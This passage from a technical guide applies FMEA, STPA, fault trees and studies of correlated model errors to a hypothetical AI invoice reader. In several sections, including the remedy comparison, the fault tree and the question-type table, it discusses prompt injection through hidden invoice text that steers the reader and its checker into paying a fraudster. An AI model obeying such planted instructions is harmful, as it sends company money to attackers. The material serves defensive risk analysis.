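The two failures that tied at 90 now differ tenfold, and the hidden instruction ranks above the wrong supplier. The money figures also have weaknesses. "One every two years" is a guess about what criminals will do, and a criminal who finds that the trick works will try it again the next day. The average doesn't show that the loss would come all at once, which matters to a company that can't easily find $120,000. Many teams can't put a price on the harm at all, for instance when a feature gives medical advice.

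### Action priority

Carmakers doubted the RPN long before they dropped it. AIAG (2008), the manual of a North American car industry group, suggested that companies not use it as their main way of assessing risk. AIAG (2019), a handbook the group wrote with its German counterpart, replaced the RPN with *action priority*. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, later added the method to its own FMEA standard as an option.

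Under action priority, the team gives the same three scores but looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and rates each combination high, medium or low. For a high priority, the team must act or record a strong reason for believing that the current controls are enough. For a medium priority, it should do one or the other. For a low priority, it doesn't have to do either.

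Barsalou condenses the table into a one-page matrix, which separates the two tied rows. The hidden instruction (9, 2, 5) is rated medium and the missing amount (3, 6, 5) is rated low. The wrong amount is rated high and the wrong supplier medium.

This ranking is better, but it still depends on the same guesses. If the team decides the manager's review is slightly more reliable and lowers the detection score for hidden instructions from 5 to 4, the priority falls from medium to low and nobody has to do anything. If it raises the score to 7, the priority becomes high. A team should therefore also look up the neighbouring scores and, when it has no data behind a score, use the highest priority it finds.

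Action priority also helps in choosing between remedies. Suppose the invoice team could afford only one of two defences against hidden instructions:

- A program that looks for invisible text would lower the detection score from 5 to 2.
- A rule that holds any payment more than $1,000 above the supplier's previous highest bill, until a person approves it, would lower the severity score from 9 to 6.

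The detector has the better RPN, at 36 against 60 for the payment rule, while action priority is low for both. If attackers push occurrence from 2 to 6, or about 50 attempts a month, the detector still has the better RPN, at 108 against 180, but action priority is now high with the detector and only medium with the payment rule. Action priority gives the better ranking here, because the company would lose about $300,000 a month with the detector if it missed one attempt in twenty, compared with about $25,000 with the rule and the manager's review. When someone is trying to cause the failure, limiting the damage is usually safer than relying on the failure being rare.

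Action priority may not save much work. Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of scores and found that 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, a threshold some guides recommend. Only 3,199 had a high action priority, but adding the medium ones brought the total to about 5,250, so a company saves effort only if it doesn't act on the medium ones. Random scores are also a poor guide to any particular company, since a real team's scores cluster around the kinds of failure its product has. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* compared the two methods on a real radiotherapy process. The same failures ranked highest under both, and action priority took less time, although some agreement was inevitable because both rankings used the same scores.

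In the car industry's original scheme, as Bowles describes it, the detection score reflected how likely later tests were to catch a problem. But the invoice reader makes new mistakes every day after it has passed its tests, so its team needs to score how likely someone is to catch each wrong output in use. The 2019 handbook's supplement on monitoring and system response covers this kind of problem and is probably a better model for an AI feature than the main procedure. The SAE version of the supplement has separate rating criteria for frequency and monitoring.

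### Whether two teams find the same failures

Shebl, Franklin and Barber tested this in two hospitals belonging to the same English National Health Service trust. Two teams of mixed professions separately analysed the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, sets out their results side by side:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
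|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total of all RPNs | 1,165 | 4,518 | – |

The teams also disagreed about which five failures were the most serious. A hospital that ran only one of these exercises would have spent its money on different problems depending on who was on the team.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failure modes both teams missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same arithmetic here gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 failure modes, of which the two teams together found 83. The estimate assumes that every failure is equally easy to think of. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher.

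Shebl and colleagues later compared the lists with incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. The teams had anticipated 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams had also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Staff don't report everything, which weakens the comparison of frequencies, but incomplete reporting doesn't explain why the teams overlooked missed doses. These resemble the invoice reader's "no answer" row, and a team that concentrates on wrong outputs can easily forget that a missing output is also a failure.

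Radiotherapy departments have had similar trouble. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis*, two institutions that used the same treatment technique shared only six of their 20 highest-ranked failures. The researchers attributed this mainly to differences in how each institution ran the procedure, which would make some of the disagreement legitimate. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports disagreement within a single British centre, which that explanation can't account for. Colleagues there scored 34 failure modes individually, and their scores for half of the failure modes varied by more than five points on at least one scale. When they met to agree on scores, they also removed two failure modes and added four.

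Listing and ranking failures takes time that people may not have. Westgard quotes an estimate by Franklin, Shebl and Barber that a typical healthcare FMEA takes 96 staff hours, with eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half each. During the six-month trial in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in children's hospital care proposed 19 topics and completed eight. They dropped seven others because the participants had no time.

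These studies were all done in hospitals, and a software team with logs of every output may do better. But a team should assume that its first list of failures is perhaps half complete. It can find more failures in the same number of hours by having two small groups write separate lists and then merging them, and by checking the result against complaints and past incidents. It should also describe each failure concretely. In the radiotherapy comparison of ranking methods, physicists' scores moved closer together after they rewrote vague failure modes as specific scenarios. "The reader takes the pre-tax subtotal as the amount due" will get more consistent scores than "extraction error".

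### Lists made for AI

Several groups have published prompts and ready-made lists to help teams remember failures that are common in AI products. Google's *People + AI Guidebook* starts with what users experience. The worksheet for Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, the guidebook's chapter on the subject, includes an error audit. A team collects the errors that users already notice and those it can predict, then sorts them into categories:

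- A *system limitation* means that the feature can't give the right answer, or any answer. The invoice reader has one when it meets a locked file.
- A *context error* occurs when the feature works as designed but does not fit what the user expected. A clerk may assume that the reader has deducted the discount for early payment when it has returned the full amount printed on the invoice.
- A *background error* is the guidebook's name for a silent failure. Underpaying the tax is an example.

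For each error, the team asks how it affects the user and whether the stakes are high. The team then looks for the source, which might be the training data, the user's input, an answer that is correct but irrelevant, or a conflict with another system. Google PAIR warns that user feedback is unlikely to reveal background errors, so the team needs a separate quality assurance process to look for them.

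The audit is quick, and someone with no engineering training can take part. In the audit's advice on risk, Google PAIR lists "extremely high system confidence" among the signs that the risk of an error is lower, but that holds only if the feature's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. When it is not, high confidence raises the risk because it leads people not to check.

A different group of failures starts during development. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, published in 2025 by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues at the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland, treats building a model as a production process. It divides the process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model, and supplies a template with possible failures and remedies for each. Under "collect data requests", for example, it lists an incomplete request,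 which leads to an incomplete training set, and suggests bringing in people who know the field. An accounts clerk might have pointed out that German invoices use a different number format.

The method is useful for finding causes early, but it does not produce a complete failure record. A team could know that the data request was incomplete without knowing what a customer will see or how staff will notice. The method also kept the RPN, six years after the car industry's handbook had replaced it.

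The developers have since revised it in *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). They added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses hazards in the whole system before collecting any data, and a step for constructing the *ground truth*, the answers that the model learns to treat as correct. The invoice team would have to decide in that second step whether "amount" includes tax. The developers also wrote new scoring criteria, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous when teams applied them to machine learning. Hospital teams scored the same failures very differently despite centuries of shared medical vocabulary, so the new criteria need a trial in which separate teams score the same model.

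Pan and colleagues offer the broadest ready-made list, a table they call AI-FMEA. It gives typical causes, detection signals and engineering controls for each of 12 failure modes. They assign each mode to one or more levels: a technical component, the loop in which an AI agent chooses and checks its steps, the agent's conduct, or the network and governance around it. The list covers familiar problems, such as unsupported statements and overconfidence, and newer ones, such as agents that keep acting on outdated memories or lose critical facts when they pass work to one another.

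The column of signals is the most helpful part. For hostile content such as hidden instructions, one signal is a discrepancy in how software parses the input. The invoice team could test for this by extracting the text from each file, reading the text from an image of the same page, and stopping any invoice where the two differ. White letters on a white background would appear in the extracted text but not in the text read from the image.

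The table has no columns for effect or severity, so a team must add both. Some entries are also causes rather than failures that anyone could observe. One example is "drift", a change in the inputs over time. When drift occurs, the accounts department sees more wrong amounts on invoices from suppliers who have changed their layout, and the record should describe those errors.

### Losses when every part works

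Suppose a supplier sends an invoice with a mistake in the address, then sends a corrected copy under a new number. The reader reads both amounts correctly and matches both invoices to the right supplier. A duplicate check compares the invoice numbers, finds that they differ and lets both through. The payments system then pays the supplier twice, although every part did what its specification required. A test of the reader would count both invoices as correct, so its 2% error rate would not include the loss.

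*System Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), the main alternative to FMEA, is designed to find such cases. It treats safety as a matter of control. The team asks which commands could lead to a loss and under what circumstances, rather than how each part might fail. Engineers have used it in space, nuclear power and aviation. Rismani and colleagues describe four steps.

The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent and the people who would suffer them. For the invoice reader, the company might pay money it does not owe, or a supplier might not get money it is owed.

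Next, the team draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The reader sends the payments system commands to pay a certain amount to a certain supplier. The payments system reports completed payments to the accounts department but not to the reader. The diagram already shows a weakness, because the reader issues commands without any information about what the company has paid.

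The team then takes each command and looks for *unsafe control actions*, the ways in which giving it, or not giving it, could cause a loss. STPA uses four standard prompts:

| Prompt | The reader's command to pay |
|---|---|
| The command is missing when needed | A valid invoice falls due and no payment goes out, so the supplier stops deliveries |
| The command itself causes a loss | The reader orders payment for a delivery that the company has already paid for |
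| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The payment goes out the day before a credit note for returned goods arrives |
| The command stops too soon or continues too long | Monthly payments continue after the contract has ended |

Finally, the team works out what could cause each unsafe action. The double payment happens because the duplicate check relies on invoice numbers and the reader has no access to earlier payments. The design must therefore require the reader to check whether the company has already paid for the same delivery before ordering a payment.

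An FMEA team could also have found the double payment if it had written the function as "pay each debt once" instead of "read the amount". But people tend to describe functions in terms of the parts they are building, and STPA requires them to look at the connections between those parts. This matters more as companies link AI agents together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that a set of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe by itself.

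Unlike FMEA, STPA doesn't estimate likelihood, so a team with 60 unsafe control actions has to rank them by the size of the loss or find frequencies elsewhere. For a feature like the invoice reader, it makes sense to use FMEA for most of the list and STPA for the few commands that move money, delete data or affect someone's health.

### What practitioners thought of both methods

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then ten minutes discussing it with the participant. None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering, so their comments are informed first impressions rather than accounts of using the methods.

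They liked FMEA's structure. Many already met with colleagues to imagine what might go wrong, and they thought a fixed order of questions would improve these sessions. They were good at naming failure modes, and one suggested a chatbot that responds unfavourably to people from poorer postcodes. They valued that STPA begins with the people who could be harmed.

Participants had more trouble with scoring. A research scientist said that for many social harms "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". A team can count the invoice reader's errors, but nobody can count in advance how often a new product will, for example, discourage people from seeking help. Participants also wanted to know whose harm to score. A wrong payment is more severe for a small supplier that needs the money to pay wages than for a large company. Because FMEA has a single box for severity, the simplest remedy is to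 write a separate row for each affected group.

Participants found it difficult to list a model's functions. An engineer can consider how a bicycle's brake might fail, but a large neural network has no separate component for reading dates or recognising suppliers. Some participants suggested listing the product's intended uses instead or, as the ML FMEA later did, the steps of its development. Participants also had trouble drawing a control structure because they were unsure where to set the boundary of a system with effects across society.

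The biggest obstacle may be the companies. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought firms would need to hire new kinds of people and change what they reward. Product teams earn credit for launching features, so an analysis that delays a launch hurts them. Participants expected STPA to need more training than FMEA and wanted concrete evidence that it worked before trying it. That is reasonable, and the hospital studies suggest they should want the same evidence for FMEA.

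### Features with no complete specification

Both methods fit the invoice reader fairly well because its job is narrow, but many AI features are much more open-ended. Suppose staff can also ask questions about the invoices in plain language, such as when a bill is due, which suppliers have raised their prices, or whether a contract allows a late fee. The first step of FMEA then produces a single function, "answer the question", and a single failure mode, "answers wrongly", neither of which helps a tester.

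No one can write a complete specification for such a feature, because no one knows everything that people will ask. Its failures also don't belong to particular parts, because the same model answers every question and may do well on one kind and badly on another. Rismani's participants raised this problem about large language models and image generators, and doubted that either method would work for a system with no defined application. Their doubt about FMEA is justified if it needs a full list of functions.

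But a team can list kinds of input instead. Vinay provides a starting point with 15 failure modes of applications built on language models. Five of them concern input and context: ambiguous requests, hostile instructions, earlier conversation that the model has lost, unfamiliar subjects, and instructions that conflict. The team can then ask how bad the effect would be, which depends on what the person does with the answer. For the invoice questions, part of the list might look like this:

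| Kind of question | Likely failure | Effect if the clerk is only looking something up | Effect if the clerk pays on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one invoice | Quotes the wrong line | The clerk looks again | One wrong payment |
| About many invoices | Leaves some out of the total | A misleading report | The company settles a whole account at the wrong sum |
| Ambiguous, such as "What do we owe Miller?" when there are two Millers | Picks one without asking | Brief confusion | The wrong supplier gets the money |
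| About something the invoices don't contain | Makes up an answer | The clerk believes something false | The company pays a debt that doesn't exist |
| Contains text copied from a supplier's email | Follows an instruction in the text | Another supplier's prices appear in the answer | The company pays a fraudster |

Each row is specific enough to test. The team can also use the last two columns to decide where to spend its time, since the same mistake can lead to a misleading report or a wrongly settled account, and the two need very different amounts of work.

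This list will be incomplete too, but the team can estimate how much it misses by sorting 500 real questions from a trial into its rows. If 40 fit nowhere, the list misses about 8% of what people ask, and the team should read those 40 and add rows. If all 500 fit, the share of unlisted questions is probably below 0.6%, by the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the sample size. At 20,000 questions a month, there could still be up to 120 that nobody planned for. The estimate holds only while people keep asking the same mix of questions, and it doesn't account for all the ways an answer to a listed kind of question can be wrong.

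The list therefore needs a row for failures the team didn't foresee. The team can't name these failures, but it can name their worst effect, because that depends on what the feature has permission to do. If the question-answering feature can only display text, the worst outcome of an unforeseen question is a bad answer that a clerk might act on. If it can also order payments, the row has a severity of 9 whatever the question is.

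## Working out combined failures with fault trees

FMEA considers failures one at a time, but many losses happen only when two failures combine. Suppose the invoice team adds a second model, which compares each invoice with the amount the reader took from it and stops the payment if they differ. A misread amount now costs the company money only if the second model fails to catch it. A fault tree shows which combinations of failures lead to such a loss and, with the right numbers, how often. The diagram works about as well for AI features as for missiles, but the numbers are hard to get right because the usual formulas assume that failures are unrelated and that each has a fixed rate.

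NASA was slow to adopt the method. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an early calculation for Apollo gave such a low probability of success that the agency turned away from numerical risk analysis. It relied on FMEA and similar methods until the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up numerical methods after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) became the main reference.

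### Drawing the tree

The analyst starts with the *top event*, the one outcome the team wants to prevent, and writes its immediate causes underneath. A *gate* joins the causes to the event above them. An *OR gate* means any one cause is enough to produce the event, while an *AND gate* means all of them must happen. The analyst then does the same for each cause, stopping at *basic events*, which the team has data on or sees no reason to break down further.

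For the top event "a wrong amount is paid", the tree might look like this:

- A wrong amount is paid if either of these happens (OR):
  - The payments system converts the sum at the wrong exchange rate, after both models have finished.
  - A wrong amount gets past the second model, which takes both of these (AND):
    - The reader produces a wrong amount, for either reason (OR):
      - It misreads the invoice.
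      - It obeys hidden text in the invoice.
    - The second model fails to stop the payment, for any of these reasons (OR):
      - It accepts the wrong amount by mistake.
      - It is out of service, and payments go ahead unchecked.
      - It obeys the same hidden text.

The next step is to find the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. This tree has four. Two are single events, the wrong exchange rate and the hidden text. The other two are pairs, a misreading that the second model accepts and a misreading while the second model is out of service. A misreading combined with hidden text also leads to a wrong payment, but that pair is not minimal because the hidden text is enough by itself.

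A cut set with one event, such as the hidden text, is a single point of failure. This one is easy to overlook because an FMEA row for it would probably list the second model as a control. In the tree, the hidden text appears on both sides of the AND gate, because a dishonest supplier can use it to instruct one model to report $120,000 and the other to approve that amount.

Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against building a tree by joining FMEA rows, since the rows do not show how the causes are related. They suggest using the FMEA afterwards to check the tree for omissions. They also found that analysts more often make trees too deep than too shallow. For example, a valve has over a hundred parts, but few of them have failure data. For a neural network, "misreads the invoice" is about as deep as the team can usefully go, although the team may want separate events for different kinds of invoice.

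Each tree covers only its own top event. Paying the right amount to the wrong supplier would need another one.

### Putting numbers on the tree

If two events A and B are independent, meaning that knowing one has happened tells you nothing about the other, the gates have simple formulas:

- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR: P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

When the probabilities are small, adding them gives nearly the same answer as the OR formula. Analysts therefore usually multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and add the products.

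Suppose the team tests the second model by changing the amounts on ordinary invoices at random, and finds that it misses 5% of the wrong amounts. Suppose also that it is out of service for one invoice in 1,000 and that the payments system uses a wrong exchange rate for one in 10,000. The FMEA put successful hidden instructions at one every two years. With 10,000 invoices a month and the reader's 2% error rate, the cut sets come to this:

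| Minimal cut set | Chance per invoice | Wrong payments per month |
|---|---|---|
| The reader misreads the amount, and the second model accepts it | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 10 |
| The reader misreads the amount while the second model is out of service | 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 | 0.2 |
| The payments system uses the wrong exchange rate | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Hidden text misleads both models | 0.000004 | 0.04 |

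The total is about 11, mostly from the first row. But a fault tree records only whether each event happens, so it counts a $5 error the same as a $120,000 fraud. At $400 each, the ten payments in the first row cost $4,000 a month, while the hidden text costs $5,000 on average. A team that worries about large losses should draw a second tree with a large loss as the top event.

The first row depends on the second model's misses being independent of whatever makes the reader err. They may well not be. The reader's real mistakes come from faint scans and unfamiliar number formats rather than from random changes to ordinary invoices. If the same inputs fool the second model 90% of the time, 180 of the 200 wrong amounts get through. The second model then saves the company $8,000 a month instead of the $76,000 that the team expected, and nothing in the team's test would have warned them. (The second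 model is here only to illustrate fault trees. Later sections leave it out.)

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several parts fail because of a shared cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with three identical components, any one of which can keep a system running. Each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion uses. But if just 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a manufacturing flaw, they fail together about once in 100,000 uses, or 10,000 times as often. When a design has backups, shared causes usually affect the calculated failure rate more than anything else.

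### Programs that failed together

Software engineers hoped to avoid common causes of failure by having separate teams write the same program. In *N-version programming*, several versions run side by side and a voter takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's flap controls used two separately written programs and disconnected if the programs disagreed. Swedish railways turned signals red when their programs disagreed.

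Knight and Leveson reported the classic test of the idea in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on another million.

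If the programs failed independently, with failure rates p₁ to p₂₇, the chance that none fails on a given test would be P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, can be calculated in a similar way, and the chance that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. By the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this comes to about 127 tests in a million. Two or more programs actually failed on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

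Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. The students had made the same mistakes without copying one another, since programs from different universities shared failures. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

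Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing might remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Both explanations would apply to a learned model, whose remaining errors tend to be on inputs that are hard to read or rare in everyone's training data.

Supporters of N-version programming objected to the study. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* and complained of inaccurate statements about their work. The study was limited to one small program, and most of the students had less than a year of outside experience. It concluded only that several versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, which doesn't make them useless.

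Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the same specification with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

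Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the average is about 173, which means much of the gain came from outvoting one program that a team could have discarded. Voting also could not improve on the 27 of the 48 programs that never failed.

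### Models that make the same mistakes

Those experiments tested programs. For models that answer questions directly, the broadest evidence is from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected from guessing.

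This matters for a checker that reads the invoice from scratch and compares its answer with the reader's. Such a checker misses a mistake only if it arrives at the same wrong number. Two random mistakes would almost never match, because there are so many possible wrong numbers. But whenever both models mistake the pre-tax subtotal for the amount due, their answers match and the checker misses the mistake.

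Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. A team that replaces both its models with better ones may therefore have fewer errors in total but a checker that misses a larger share of them.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates the two effects. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

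P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the value expected if the failures were independent, and the second is the amount added by shared weaknesses. For the invoice example, with rates of 2% and 5%, the formula gives 10 + 305ρ wrong payments a month. A correlation (ρ) of about 0.56 is enough to produce the 180.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on whether claims were true or false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' internal activity, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, that rate rose slightly. The models made so many errors that the first term of the formula was about as large as the second. Errors are rarer in the invoice example, so correlation matters more. The same drop in correlation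 would cut wrong payments from about 120 a month to 89, though nobody has shown that these correlations carry over to invoices.

### Two copies of one model

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report the most direct test of a model paired with itself. They registered their hypotheses and methods before seeing any results, then ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent did part of a retail or financial task and handed it to a second. Ordinary code, with no model involved, checked whether each agent had kept to its *contract*, a set of rules for what the agent must do, including how it recovers from a breach. The first agent always ran on the same mid-sized model. The second ran on a copy of that model in 6,000 missions and on a different model in the other 12,000.

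With two copies, both agents failed on 90.0% of the missions where either failed. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of all missions, but both failed on 36.3%.

The 90.0% overlap is the number of joint failures divided by the number of missions on which at least one agent failed. The 90% in the invoice example is a miss rate, which divides the joint failures by the first model's failures alone. In that example, the reader gets 200 of the 10,000 invoices wrong, and the second model would accept a wrong amount on 500, including 180 of those 200. At least one model therefore fails on 520 invoices, so the overlap is only 180 out of 520, or about 35%, although the miss rate is 90%.

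The counts that Bhardwaj and colleagues published are enough to work out both figures:

| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Both failed | Overlap | Second failed when the first had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the first | 2,366 | 2,177 | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| A smaller model from the same company | 2,355 | 2,289 | 73.6% | 97.2% |
| A model from another company | 2,276 | 1,987 | 79.4% | 87.3% |

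The smaller model is the worst partner, although its overlap makes it look like the best. It failed on half of all missions, including nearly every one that the first agent failed. A team choosing a checker should look at the last column rather than the overlap.

Even that column is not a true miss rate, because the second agent was doing its own part of the task rather than checking the first. The handoff also inflates the figures, because bad work from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But it can't fully explain them, since two copies that never saw each other's work still had an overlap of 83% to 85% in a secondary experiment.

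After correcting for how often each model failed, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that changing the model reliably weakened the link between failures. Changing the company as well made no consistent difference. They tested only one substitute of each kind, and their agents failed more than a third of the time, far more often than a reader that fails 2% of the time. The experiment is still a good reason not to count a model's check of its own copy as a second opinion.

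### A vote among three models

Adding a third model allows a majority vote, but the voting software can fail too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, a University of Hull study published in November, include this in their formula. If v is the chance that the voter fails, and Φ is the chance that at least two of the three models fail, then

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v)Φ

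However many models the team adds, the system can't fail less often than the voter does.

To calculate Φ, they assume that a fraction γ of the best model's failures has a cause that defeats all three models. The shared failure rate is then γ times the best model's rate. Each model keeps the rest of its failures as its own:

own rate = (total rate − shared rate) / (1 − shared rate)

The system fails if the shared cause occurs or at least two models fail separately. Suppose the invoice team ran three readers, each wrong on 2% of invoices. With no shared cause, at least two would be wrong on about 12 invoices a month. If 10% of failures were shared, that would rise to about 30, and if half were shared, to about 103. A voter that failed once in 1,000 invoices would add about 10 to each figure.

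The Hull study applied this to a system that reads chemical safety pages from the European Chemicals Agency and lists the official hazard statements for a substance. Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times. Three of the 270 calls failed for technical reasons, leaving 267. The system included a hazard statement in its final answer if a majority of the models reported it.

| | Failures, substances with one statement | Failures, substances with several | Estimated failure rate |
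|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, as observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting was far better than the weakest model, but not clearly better than the best. Two weaker models can outvote a much stronger third. If the voter failed 5% of the time, the system would also lose most of its advantage over the middle model. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore advise comparing a vote with the best single model instead of the average one, since a team that decides against voting would presumably use the best.

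The vote failed only once. One of Gemini's calls was lost, so the two remaining models both had to agree. One of them omitted a hazard statement, so the answer left that statement out. The formula didn't cover this case, which in a fault tree would be a separate cut set with one model unavailable and another wrong.

The sample is too small to settle much. Ten readings of the same page are weaker evidence than readings of ten different pages, and the failures were concentrated in a few substances. All of Gemini's were on one substance, and Qwen's were on three. The two models never failed on the same substance, but this is weak evidence of independence because, with seven substances, it would happen by chance four times in seven. When the count was by substance instead of by call, the ranges for the vote and the best model overlapped. The models may also have remembered some of the classifications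 from training, since they are public.

### A rate that depends on the invoices

The second obstacle is that a model, unlike a valve, has no inherent failure rate. The reader's 2% holds only for the operational profile on which the team measured it.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and shows how much their measured performance depends on the questions. On multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%. On written answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. The two scores measure different things, so the gap is not simply a change in the error rate. But reliability also varied with the area of law and the complexity of the question. A law firm would therefore need to specify what its lawyers ask before it could put a single number on how often the model is wrong.

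The remedy is to divide the inputs into kinds, measure the error rate for each, and weight those rates by how common each kind is. Suppose that 90% of the company's invoices have familiar layouts and 10% have unusual ones, and that the reader is wrong on 1% of the familiar invoices and 11% of the unusual ones. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. If new suppliers raise the unusual share to 30%, the error rate doubles to 4%, or 400 wrong amounts a month.

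Mixing different kinds of invoice also undermines independence. Suppose the second model misses 1% of wrong amounts on familiar layouts and 41% on unusual ones, which averages to the same 5% as before. Suppose too that within each kind, the two models' failures really are independent. The number of wrong payments is then:

- familiar layouts: 9,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 a month;
- unusual layouts: 1,000 × 0.11 × 0.41, or about 45 a month.

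The total is 46, more than four times the 10 that a team would get by multiplying the two averages. Neither model influences the other, and they share no particular flaw except that the same invoices are hard for both. If the share of unusual invoices rises to 30%, the total rises to 136.

The Hull study calculated a separate failure rate for each kind of substance before combining the rates. This avoids the mistake for the differences the team knows about, but any difference in difficulty within a kind will still cause joint failures that the calculation leaves out.

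### What to use instead of independence

The traditional fix is the *beta factor*, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. The γ in the Hull study is a version of it. For valves and pumps, engineers can estimate the fraction from records of past failures. A new pair of models has no such records, so the fraction has to be guessed, and the result depends almost entirely on that guess. In the invoice example, a fraction of 10% gives 29 wrong payments a month and 90% gives 181. Tunctürk and colleagues had no estimate either, so they tried values from 0 to 1. Trying a range is reasonable if every value leads to the same decision. In the invoice example it wouldn't, because the company might pay for the result at 10% but not the one at 90%.

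Another approach is to assume nothing about how the failures are related. The rate at which both models fail can't exceed the better model's error rate, and it can be as low as zero unless the two error rates add up to more than 100%. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If the failures are independent, both models are wrong 0.5% of the time, but without that assumption the figure could be as high as 5%. For the invoice team, the range runs from no wrong payments to 200. The range is certainly correct, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to buy the second model, because 200 is the number of wrong payments the company had without it.

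The same problem affects chains of agents in which every one must succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that with four agents, each reliable 75% of the time, the guaranteed reliability of the whole chain is zero. They also tested a compromise, fitting a standard statistical model of how failures are related. In one simulation, the fitted model matched the success rates of every component and every pair, but was wrong about how often all three components succeeded together. Its 95% lower bound on reliability should have held in about 95% of trials, but it held in 36% with 250 missions and in 1% with 2,000, because more data increased confidence in the wrong estimate.

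The remaining option is to measure joint failures directly. Bhardwaj and colleagues used data from four copies of one model on 717 missions to search for the lowest reliability consistent with the results. Using only the success rates of individual agents and pairs, they could guarantee that all four would succeed on at least 24.6% of missions. Adding the results for groups of three raised this to 41.2%, which is still below the observed 53.3% but high enough to be of some use.

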